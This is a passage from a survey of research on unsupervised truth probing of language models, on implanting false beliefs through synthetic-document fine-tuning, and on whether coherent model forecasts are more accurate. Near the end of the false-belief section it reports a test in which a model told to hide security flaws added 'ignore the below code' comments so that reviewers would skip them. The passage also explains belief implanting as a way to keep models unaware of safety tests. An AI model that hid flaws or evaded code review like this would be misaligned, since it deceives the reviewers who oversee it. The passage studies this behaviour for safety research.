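The method starts with a set of yes-or-no questions, such as "Do spiders have eight legs?" The researchers make two texts from each question, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and record the model's activations for both. To remove the effect of the last word itself, they subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. They hope that the main remaining difference is that one text is true and the other false.

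A small classifier called a probe then turns the activations for each text into a score between 0 and 1. It takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant, and squeezes the result into that range. Let p⁺ be the score for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the score for the "No" text. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts the probe to minimise the average of this loss over all questions:

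L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two scores sum to one, so it checks negation. A useless probe that gave every text 0.5 would pass this check. The second term, the confidence loss, is zero only if one of the scores is zero, so it penalises such a probe. If p⁺ is 0.8 and p⁻ is 0.3, the consistency loss is 0.1² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.3² = 0.09. The total is zero only if one text scores 1 and the other 0.

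To answer a question, the probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.75 in this example. Scores above 0.5 stand for one answer and scores below 0.5 for the other, but the loss doesn't determine which is "yes", because a probe with zero loss still has zero loss if all its answers are reversed. Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling was more accurate, so they used the correct answers for this one choice.

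They tested six models on ten datasets, with tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews and answering questions about a passage. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of the datasets. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. When they put absurd answers to other questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS still scored 83.8% on it. They caution that correct answers at the start had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may have confused the model rather than made it imitate falsehoods.

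They also applied a simpler method, principal component analysis (PCA), to the differences between the paired activations. PCA finds the direction along which data vary most. It has no consistency term, yet it scored 70.1%, almost as high as CCS.

### Zero loss for any yes-or-no feature

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. For any feature h that is either 1 or 0 for each question, a probe can give the "Yes" text a score of h and the "No" text a score of 1 − h. The consistency loss is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which is zero. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller of h and 1 − h, which is also zero because one of them is always 0.

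Suppose the questions are "Do spiders have eight legs?" and "Does copper conduct electricity?", and h is 1 if the question is about an animal.

| Text | Score from a truth probe | Score from an animal probe |
|---|---|---|
| Do spiders have eight legs? Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Do spiders have eight legs? No | 0 | 0 |
| Does copper conduct electricity? Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Does copper conduct electricity? No | 0 | 1 |

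For the copper question, the animal probe's consistency loss is [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 and its confidence loss is 0² = 0. Both probes have zero loss on both questions, but the animal probe gets the copper question wrong. Reversing its answers would make it right about copper and wrong about spiders.

The animal probe's answers describe a possible world in which spiders have eight legs and copper does not conduct. With 1,000 logically unrelated questions, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of answers have zero loss, and only one is entirely correct.

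Farquhar and colleagues also proved a version for probes that don't reach zero loss. Given any probe and any set of answers, they construct a second probe that gives those answers by subtracting both of the original probe's scores from 1 wherever its answer differs from the chosen one. For example, scores of 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7. The average of the first score and 1 minus the second falls from 0.75 to 0.25, so the answer flips. The consistency loss stays at 0.01. The original confidence loss falls from 0.09 to 0.04, but only because it rewards scores near 0 and not scores near 1. Farquhar and colleagues removed this asymmetry by using the distance from the nearer end of the scale, which gives 0.04 in both cases. With this correction, the two probes have exactly the same loss, whichever answers were chosen.

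These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe based on a weighted sum of activations may not be able to produce some sets of answers. A defender of CCS could therefore accept the theorems and still expect truth to be the feature that training finds in practice, and only experiments can settle whether it is.

### Which feature training finds

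Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments on Google DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B and two versions of Google's 11-billion-parameter T5. In each setting, they trained 50 CCS probes from different random starting points.

In one experiment, the probes were meant to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. With Chinchilla, the probes' accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, no better than chance, and many instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. Both texts in a pair end in the same random word, so these probes must have used a combination of the word and the label before it.

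In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert and said, at random, that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes for Chinchilla then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. The version of T5 trained to follow instructions showed the same pattern only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. The probes may only have detected whether the word for her opinion matched the label at the end, and Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that the probes had found a representation of Alice's beliefs.

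In a third experiment, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion of the text in question. Its examples showed her identifying topics correctly, except that she refused to call anything a company because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer, although they did well on other topics. PCA mostly gave the correct answers, and the instruction-trained T5 did not show this effect.

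The activations still contained information about the correct answers, since probes trained on those answers worked well in all these experiments. The distraction also wasn't always the most prominent feature. When Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" and "Shed" to the topic task, the correct topic was more prominent in Chinchilla's activations, and PCA found it. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), CCS assumes that knowledge is the most salient feature left once the researchers have removed the difference between "Yes" and "No".

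### Findings from 2025 and 2026

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) explains why prominence matters so much. Schouten and Bloem trained probes on Llama-2-7b with only one of the two loss terms at a time. On five datasets where the full method scored 87% to 100%, the confidence term alone gave 81% to 100%, while the consistency term alone gave only 60% to 70%. The confidence term rewards scores near 0 or 1, which a probe can most easily produce along directions in which the activations vary a lot. So most of the method's performance comes from the term that Burns and colleagues added to exclude a trivial solution, and that term favours whatever is prominent.

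Schouten and Bloem also found a distracting feature that nobody had added to the data. In a dataset about plausible causes and effects, the feature that best fitted the negation pattern was whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second-best feature predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy.

Other unsupervised methods have the same weakness. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, PCA and several newer methods on Llama 3.1 in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when extra punctuation was added and less than 2 when the tense changed, presumably because the model represents these features less prominently. When the prompt asked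 whether political statements were factually correct, the answers from nearly every method matched the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts. Combining several probes helped in some cases, but not reliably.

Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed. People most need an unsupervised method when they have no correct answers to check against, which is also when they can't tell that the probe has found the wrong feature. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), which builds on CCS, still interprets a probe's score as the model's internal estimate of truth, but low loss alone doesn't justify that interpretation.

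Consistency can still help when researchers have some correct answers. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used known correct answers to train a probe on the question "Is the proposed answer correct?" The probe scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one with probability 0.815, but this fell to 0.650 when the question asked whether the answer was incorrect. They then compared activations for the same input under different instructions to find the directions that reflected how the model had to respond, a step that needed no correct answers. Removing these directions from the probe raised the probability for the negated question to 0.802.

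### Whether stricter checks would find the truth

The strongest defence of the original idea is that negation is a very weak check, and truth satisfies many stronger ones. Burns and colleagues suggested adding more constraints, and *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (2023) extended the method to the logic of rankings.

A conjunction check would catch the animal probe. The check adds a third question, "Do spiders have eight legs and does copper conduct electricity?" The probe answers "yes" because the question mentions an animal. But it has already answered "no" to the copper question, and a conjunction can't be true if one of its parts is false. Probes that track random words or other superficial features would usually fail in the same way.

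Conjunctions can also show which of the probe's answers means "yes". If the two original questions have opposite answers, their conjunction must be false, but a probe with its answers reversed will label it true. Burns and colleagues therefore suggest using such cases to choose the labelling without needing to know any correct answers.

But a character who believes that spiders have eight legs and that copper doesn't conduct would answer "no" to the conjunction and pass. The negation check allows eight sets of answers to the three questions, and the conjunction check reduces them to four, one for each combination of answers to the first two. Adding more compounds of those two questions won't reduce the number further, because their answers follow from the first two answers.

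Implication checks have a similar limit. If all metals conduct electricity and copper is a metal, then copper conducts. This rules out one of the eight possible sets of answers to those three statements, the one that accepts the first two and denies the third. A character who denies both that copper conducts and that all metals conduct still passes, unless the tester supplies the correct answer.

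Burns has argued that few features would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. Real people often contradict themselves, so strict consistency checks might eliminate many of these viewpoints. But the checks could also eliminate the model's representation of truth, if that representation is as sensitive to wording as the probe that Jang and colleagues trained.

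The best evidence for the defence comes from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), whose method uses more than logical consistency. It labels a set of statements true or false so that the model can predict each label from the others, and adds simple rules, such as that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right. Llama 3 models trained on these labels scored 77.0% on checking maths solutions and 90.9% on questions about common misconceptions, close to the 78.1% and 92.0% they reached with correct labels. CCS scored 67% and 63% on the same two tasks.

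Wen and colleagues attribute most of this success to the labels predicting one another. The logical rules mainly prevent trivial solutions, such as labelling everything true. But labels can predict one another under any concept the model has learned well, including political leaning. A method that needs less computation, and that Canavan and colleagues say produces similarly accurate labels, still labelled their political statements by political leaning. Wen and colleagues' method also does no better than chance when nothing leads the model to the intended concept, as when they defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun.

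Stricter checks would be most useful when combined with some known answers. If the checks left 16 candidate features, four well-chosen questions with known answers could be enough to identify the right one. This would fail if a wrong candidate agreed with the truth on every question people can check. The predictor that forecasts warnings perfectly but understates the harm after them is an example, as long as nobody observes the harm.

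## Language models given false beliefs on purpose

The biased predictors described so far are coherent because they compute every answer from a single distribution. A language model has no explicit distribution over possible worlds to work from. It learned from a large amount of text in which facts support one another in ways nobody has listed, so giving it a false belief might always leave contradictions somewhere in its answers. If so, the limit on consistency tests would matter only for idealised predictors.

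Researchers have tested something close to this by giving models false beliefs on purpose. One practical reason is to see how a model behaves when it doesn't know it is in a safety test. Their results suggest that a model can stick to a plausible falsehood across many kinds of question, but that under scrutiny it tends to abandon a falsehood that conflicts with basic knowledge.

### How researchers implant a false fact

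The usual method is synthetic document fine-tuning, which *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. Researchers first describe a world in which the false fact is true, for example one where bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model extracts the key claims from this description, lists kinds of document that might mention them, and writes and revises thousands of such documents. The researchers then train the target model to predict this text, much as its developers first trained it on ordinary text. The documents mention the fact as something already known, and the model has to apply what it learned from them in conversation.

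Wang and colleagues implanted 12 false facts, usually with 40,000 documents per fact. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and repeated the tests on three other models. They say a model believes a claim if it consistently behaves in accordance with that claim, and they leave open whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. They sorted the facts into four groups by how much each conflicted with what the model had learned in its original training.

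| Group | Example of a false fact | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia gave up its bid to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of the event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself with methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

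Slocum and colleagues compared document training with two other methods. One puts the false fact in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. For this method, they had another model write 20 persuasive prompts and used the most effective. The other, AlphaEdit, directly changes the weights that link a subject to a fact about it.

Document training normally requires a new model for each set of facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed between special markers in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on documents about as many as 10,000 facts, with each document preceded by the fact it was about, and then tested the model on new facts. They counted an answer as belief only if it followed the false fact without mentioning the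 prompt as the source. On simple questions, the rate of belief was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

### Indirect questions and practical tasks

A model that has only memorised a sentence will repeat it when asked, but its other responses won't reflect it. Slocum and colleagues therefore used three tests that don't involve asking about the fact directly. For the baking example, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hotter ovens wear out. A second language model classified each response as fitting the false fact or the true one, and the researchers excluded responses that didn't clearly fit either.

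Both the document-trained and the prompted models usually reasoned from the false fact, although they did so less reliably in the practical tasks when the fact was egregious. The directly edited models mostly failed, often picking up one aspect or consequence of the false fact without the rest. A consistency test can catch this kind of piecemeal change.

Some implanted beliefs changed the models' answers on other topics. A model trained on the inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The models also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents were in English.

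When Slocum and colleagues used more kinds of document but kept the total at 40,000, the model's answers to direct questions hardly changed, while its answers to indirect questions agreed with the false fact much more often. A tester who compared direct with indirect answers would therefore be more likely to expose a model trained on paraphrases of one text than a model trained on varied documents.

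Sutradhar and Roger's single model came close to models trained on one fact each when working out consequences or making rough estimates, except on events after the cutoff. It had no information about those events, so it tended to cite the prompt as its source.

### Challenge and self-scrutiny

Prompted and document-trained models differ most when someone challenges them. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This greatly reduced the prompted models' belief in the false facts but only slightly reduced that of the document-trained models. One false fact was that Kansas voters had passed a 2022 amendment removing abortion protections from the state constitution. The document-trained model still said the amendment had passed, while the prompted model correctly said voters had rejected it.

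In another test, a second model argued against the false fact for four turns and pointed out contradictions. The document-trained models kept most of their implanted beliefs, apart from some egregious ones. When Slocum and colleagues brought up outside facts that conflicted with an implanted belief, the models often accepted both and said vaguely that the matter required a nuanced understanding. This is evidence that the belief persists, but not that it is coherent, because explaining away the contradiction doesn't remove it from the models' answers.

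Longer reasoning did little to weaken the implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens (words or word fragments). None of their four ways of extending the reasoning consistently reduced belief, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. They caution that current training may not teach models to question their beliefs. Larger models believed the implanted facts at least as much as smaller ones, in families ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. But the newest models in these studies date from 2025, and better reasoners might make more use of a contradiction.

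Implanted beliefs weakened when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But the original model moved just as readily toward the falsehood when the search supported that instead. The experiment therefore shows mainly that search results sway models, and it doesn't establish that the model had retained the truth.

Another possibility is that the trained model is only playing a role. Slocum and colleagues tested this by telling a model that hadn't been trained on the documents to pretend that the false fact was true. It pretended well on direct questions, but much worse when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. They then tested both models in situations where the false answer would cause real harm. For subtle facts and events before the cutoff, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the document-trained one. So role-play doesn't explain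 the results well, at least for these facts.

Sutradhar and Roger tested whether their model could be talked out of a false belief by asking whether it was sure, then telling it that authoritative sources disagreed. It held on to the false fact more often than the original model with a prompt, but less often than models trained on that one fact. Further training that rewarded the model for not naming the prompt as its source narrowed the gap, but they warn that this trained the model on their own measure of belief, which makes a high score harder to trust.

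### Whether internal probes read the falsehood as true

A model could give false answers while its activations still represented them as false. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on labelled true and false statements of general knowledge, then applied it to pairs of statements about each implanted fact. They counted a success only when the probe classified the false statement as true and the original true one as false. Success was common for both prompted and document-trained models, except on the most egregious facts. But the prompted models often abandoned the same facts when challenged, so the probe result is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

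They also built a harder test, in which the probe could learn from other implanted facts. They put 20 false and 20 true facts into the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics they had not implanted. For each of the 60 topics, the probe trained on the other 59 and then classified the one left out. It missed every false event after the cutoff and three of the five before it, but identified the other false facts, including the subtle and egregious ones.

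Even a correct classification may not mean the model disbelieves the fact. Slocum and colleagues found that the probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seemed. The generated documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, which the probe may have detected. Including true implanted facts controls for some of these differences, but probably not all.

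Sutradhar and Roger instead used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of a network into the words they make more likely. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared while the model answered. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false fact, but when the trained model did so, they were no more prominent than when it recalled true facts. The training also weakened the signal, to a lesser extent, for false statements outside the special markers, so part of the effect may be that the model became less likely to represent statements in the prompt as false in general.

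### Where implanting fails

The inverse cube law is the clearest example of an implanted belief that a model applies inconsistently. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the trained Claude model used the law to solve a physics problem, but chose the inverse square law when it was shown descriptions of both and asked which was more likely to be true. Slocum and colleagues' model also used the false law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. A tester who asked both kinds of question would find the conflict without knowing any physics.

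A tester can also check whether the inverse cube law's implications conflict with the model's other beliefs. Mars is about 1.52 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. For roughly circular orbits, Newton's laws of motion and an inverse square law make the length of a planet's year proportional to its distance to the power 1.5, so a year on Mars should last about 1.9 Earth years, which it does. With an inverse cube law, the year is proportional to the distance squared, which gives 2.3 Earth years. If a model's beliefs include the cube law, the laws of motion and the usual figures for Mars, they can't all be true. As with the incoherent stock forecasts, the tester learns that at least one belief is false but not which one.

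Every other planet, moon and satellite provides a similar check. To remove the contradictions, a researcher would have to change all these figures or invent a reason why the cube law doesn't change them. Slocum and colleagues describe their altered worlds in detail partly to settle such questions, but the documents can't cover everything the model has learned about orbits.

A false event usually has fewer connections to other facts than a false law like the cube law. One of Wang and colleagues' false facts was that twelve nations were bidding to host the 2034 men's football World Cup, when Saudi Arabia was the only bidder. This conflicts with little besides reports of the bidding, which the training documents can replace. Training on it is more like changing a prior and recomputing the few answers that depend on it, while training on the cube law is more like altering a couple of answers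 and leaving the rest unchanged.

Contradictions may not be the whole explanation, because a model is also likely to have seen far more evidence for the inverse square law than for the result of a bidding contest. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the original model gave to the false answer predicted how well implanting worked, accounting for about 60% of the variation on most tests. Models also tend to give high probability to facts with many connections, so these studies can't separate the two effects. But either effect can leave the model giving the false answer in some contexts and the true answer in others, which a consistency test can detect.

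### From consistent answers to coherent probabilities

These studies mostly measure whether a model's answers agree across contexts, but answers can agree even when the model's probabilities are incoherent. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* gives the example of training a model to believe that astronomers discovered a new planet in 2025, which might also make it expect new astronomy textbooks in 2026. Suppose the trained model gives the discovery a probability of 0.9, and new textbooks a probability of 0.8 if the discovery happened. To be coherent, it must give new textbooks a probability of at least 0.72. If it gives them 0.30, its probabilities are incoherent, even if it affirms the discovery whenever asked.

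Disagreement between answers can also make a coherent model look incoherent. After a model was trained on one egregious false fact, 80% of its graded answers to open-ended questions agreed with it. Two of these answers picked at random would conflict about 32% of the time. But a model that coherently gave the false fact a probability of 0.8, and drew each answer at random with that probability, would contradict itself just as often. A tester would have to ask for the model's probabilities to distinguish uncertainty from incoherence.

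Slocum and colleagues also note that they implanted isolated facts, not large systems of connected beliefs. A bias toward safe outcomes would affect many forecasts at once, and a small shift in each might conflict less with the model's other knowledge than one blatant falsehood does. None of these experiments tests that. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* comes somewhat closer, with models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. The political shift weakened on less closely related questions but still affected a separate task measuring gender bias.

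In all these experiments, the researchers chose the falsehoods, and believing them served no goal the model already had. The closest to an exception is a trap that Wang and colleagues set for a model whose system prompt told it to hide security flaws in the code it wrote. They implanted the false claim that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". The model sometimes added these comments, which would have made its flaws easier to find. Yet when the researchers showed it the true and false accounts side by side, it almost always recognised the false one. To pursue its assigned goal, the model had used a claim that it rejected when asked to judge it, so a tester could have found the inconsistency by asking.

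## Language-model forecasts measured for both coherence and accuracy

The experiments with implanted beliefs mostly checked whether a model's answers agreed with each other. Other researchers have asked ordinary language models for probabilities, measured how coherent and accurate these were, and found that more coherent models are usually more accurate. This seems to conflict with the proof that a coherent predictor can have any distribution, however inaccurate.

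### Fifteen models forecasting stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar, whose stock forecasts provided the earlier three-bet example, compared 15 models on the same task. They picked 50 trading days at random between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day, for a total of 100 cases. In each case, a model saw the stock's last 60 daily returns but not its name, and gave probabilities for 14 events based on the next day's return. They asked each question in a separate session so that the model couldn't see its other answers.

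Incoherence, measured as the largest guaranteed profit per unit of stake, varied by a factor of about 100 across the models, from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two measures ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical rankings). Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in guaranteed profit and only 32 in Brier score.

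Accuracy varied so little because the next day's return is very hard to predict. A forecaster who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25. If returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster who knew this but nothing about the particular stock would score about 0.205 on average. All 15 models scored close to 0.205, so the accuracy ranking depends on small differences.

Incoherence can cause some of these differences directly. A profit of 0.199 means that at least one of the 14 answers must change by 0.199 to make the set coherent. By the geometry behind de Finetti's theorem, moving the answers to the nearest coherent set would reduce the total squared error by at least 0.199², or about 0.04, whatever the stock did. Averaged over 14 questions, that improves the Brier score by about 0.003, which is noticeable because the gap between the best and worst models is only 0.019. The improvement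 would be larger if several answers had to change.

Memory may also contribute to the correlation. Some of the models had training data from after the test period began, so they may have seen the returns they were supposed to forecast. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a model that had memorised the outcomes would show no incoherence and have an excellent Brier score. This is less of a concern for GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released before the test period.

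In another experiment, Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions in a single prompt. The guaranteed profit fell almost to zero, to about what rounding would produce. They report no Brier score for these forecasts, so we can't tell whether accuracy also improved. A model given all the questions together can make its forecasts consistent with each other even if it starts from a bad estimate.

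### Seven models and questions with exact answers

A single day's return is weak evidence about whether a probability was right, so Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, constructed questions whose correct probabilities can be calculated. LawZero's proposed predictor, Scientist AI, would be trained with a penalty for inconsistent probabilities, and Potash wanted to know how consistent current models are without such training.

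One question is whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Three news sources have reported on it. The prompt gives the accuracy rates of careful and careless sources and each source's past record. The correct probability of closure is 0.307. The same value comes from averaging over whether one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful. The newspaper is careful with probability 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it isn't, so the overall probability is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

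Potash asked for each of these probabilities separately, then compared the model's direct answer with the one he calculated by combining its other probabilities in this way. He calls the difference, in log-odds, the residual. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The other questions were about machine faults and claims made up of several linked facts. Some prompts gave every number, while others used words such as "usually".

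In the table, the errors are those of the direct answers, and both residuals and errors are in log-odds.

| Model | Mean residual | Rank correlation of residual and error | Mean error when residual is at most 0.1 | Mean error when residual is above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
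| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.68 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 |

For every model, answers with larger residuals tended to have larger errors, so a user could use the residual to pick out unreliable answers without knowing the truth. The figures for large residuals are rough for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which had only two and four such cases. The more coherent models were also generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 between mean residual and mean error across the seven models.

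The answers with small residuals weren't especially close to the truth. They were off by 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds on average, or about 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%. GPT-6.1 Sol had the smallest mean residual, 0.08, but its mean error across all questions was 0.34. Most of its error must therefore have affected the direct and combined answers alike, so comparing them can't reveal it.

The wording of the prompts explains much of this. The models' direct answers were off by 0.09 on average when the prompts gave every number, and by 0.69 when the prompts used words. Suppose the official answers assume "usually" means 85%, but a model takes it to mean 70%. If the model uses 70% in every calculation, its answers will be coherent but will differ from the official ones. Potash acknowledges that his measure of error partly reflects how models translate words into numbers. It is debatable whether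 such a model has made a mistake, but one assumption, applied consistently, can shift a whole set of answers without causing a contradiction.

As Potash notes, part of the correlation between residual and error is also simple arithmetic. If a model gives 0.50 directly and 0.73 by the indirect route, the two answers are 1 log-odds unit apart, so their errors must total at least 1 wherever the truth lies. If the two errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, the size of the gap has a correlation of about 0.46 with the size of the direct answer's error. Potash used rank correlations, which can differ a little from this ordinary correlation, but 0.46 is within the range he found. His results therefore don't require any deeper link between coherence and knowledge.

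A large residual doesn't show which answer is more accurate. When Gemini's direct and combined answers were far apart, the combined answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time, compared with only 28% for Claude Haiku. Across all questions, the combined answer beat the direct one less than half the time for every model.

### Consistency as a predictor of accuracy

If coherent models are usually more accurate, then a consistency test might identify good forecasters years before anyone knows the outcomes. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested this idea in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) on models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had generated from news articles, all about events that took place after the models' training data ended.

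They used these questions to build sets of related ones for ten checks, such as negation and conjunction. For each set, they calculated how much a trader could guarantee winning by betting against the forecasts. They compared the trader's average winnings against each forecaster with that forecaster's Brier score, so a positive correlation means more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

| Check | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
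|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional-probability check predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. Forecasters who were more consistent on the negation check were somewhat less accurate on the news questions but more accurate on the other set. The 0.92 correlation is the highest of 40, since each of the ten checks was measured in two ways on two sets of questions. With that many correlations and few forecasters, some are likely to be high by chance.

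Paleka and colleagues excluded forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. Very weak models tend to be both inconsistent and inaccurate, so including them would have made the correlation look stronger.

They also attribute part of the correlation to general ability, since better models are both more consistent and more accurate. To judge how much general ability could explain, they correlated the models' Brier scores with their error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. The correlation was 0.55 for the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 for the news questions. Combined consistency predicted forecasting accuracy slightly better than the exam did, at least for this small group of models.

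Paleka and colleagues tested whether making a model's forecasts more coherent also makes them more accurate, as it should if coherence itself produced accuracy. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, takes a question, generates related ones, and asks GPT-4o-mini for a probability on each. It then finds the coherent probabilities that would let a trader make the largest guaranteed profit against the model's answers, and gives the one for the original question as its forecast.

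Suppose the model gives 0.70 to an event and 0.50 to its negation. The program changes these to about 0.60 and 0.40, and returns 0.60. In the experiments, forecasts adjusted this way became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they didn't reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

This is compatible with the theorem that every incoherent forecast has a coherent one that scores better in every world, because the theorem is about the total score for all the questions and ArbitrageForecaster keeps only one of the adjusted answers. If the event in the example happens, the squared error for the original question rises from 0.09 to 0.16, while the error for its negation falls from 0.25 to 0.16. The total error falls, but the answer the user sees gets worse. If the original 0.70 was a good estimate, combining it with a bad answer to a rephrased question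 will usually make it worse.

A forecaster can also pass some checks without trying to predict anything. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to every question passes the negation check, the paraphrase check and a check based on total probability. They expect that passing a wide variety of checks would be difficult without a consistent model of the world. However, a consistent model can still be wrong. They also warn that training a model to pass consistency checks may improve its score without making its forecasts more accurate.

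*JevBench* (Feng, 2026) ran 50 consistency checks on small models that choose among fixed answers. The 21 real models scored between 56.5 and 83.9 out of 100. A program that ignored the text and gave every available answer the same probability scored higher, at 89.4, although its accuracy was no better than chance. Even this program isn't fully coherent, because merging two of four options changes their combined probability from 1/2 to 1/3.

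### How much miscalibration a failed test can prove

A correlation between coherence and accuracy describes models on average, but a failed consistency test can prove that an individual predictor's probabilities are miscalibrated by at least a certain amount. Kato works out this minimum and shows that it depends on the definition of calibration.

Suppose a predictor answers "A?" and "not A?" for many items, and each of these four pairs of answers occurs a quarter of the time:

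| Group | Answer to "A?" | Answer to "not A?" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 5/4 |

The average answer to each question is 1/2, and the averages sum to 1, so a tester who looks only at averages finds nothing wrong.

A strict definition requires both answers to match the frequencies within each group. In group 1, the frequencies of A and not A must sum to 1, but the answers sum to 1/2, so the two errors total at least 1/2, or 1/4 per question. The same is true in group 2. In groups 3 and 4, the sum is off by 1/4, so the error is at least 1/8 per question. The average error over the four groups is therefore at least 3/16 per question.

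The more usual definition takes one question at a time and pools all items that received the same answer to it. Groups 1 and 2 both have the answer 1/2 to "not A?", so the tester pools them. If A never happens in group 1 and always happens in group 2, these two groups form Kato's earlier example of calibrated but incoherent answers.

The answers in groups 3 and 4 can't be right on both questions. If A never happens in group 3 and always happens in group 4, the answers to "A?" are right. But the answer to "not A?" is 3/4 in group 3, where the frequency is 1, and 1/4 in group 4, where the frequency is 0. That is an error of 1/4 on one of the two questions for half of the items, or an average of 1/16 over all questions and items.

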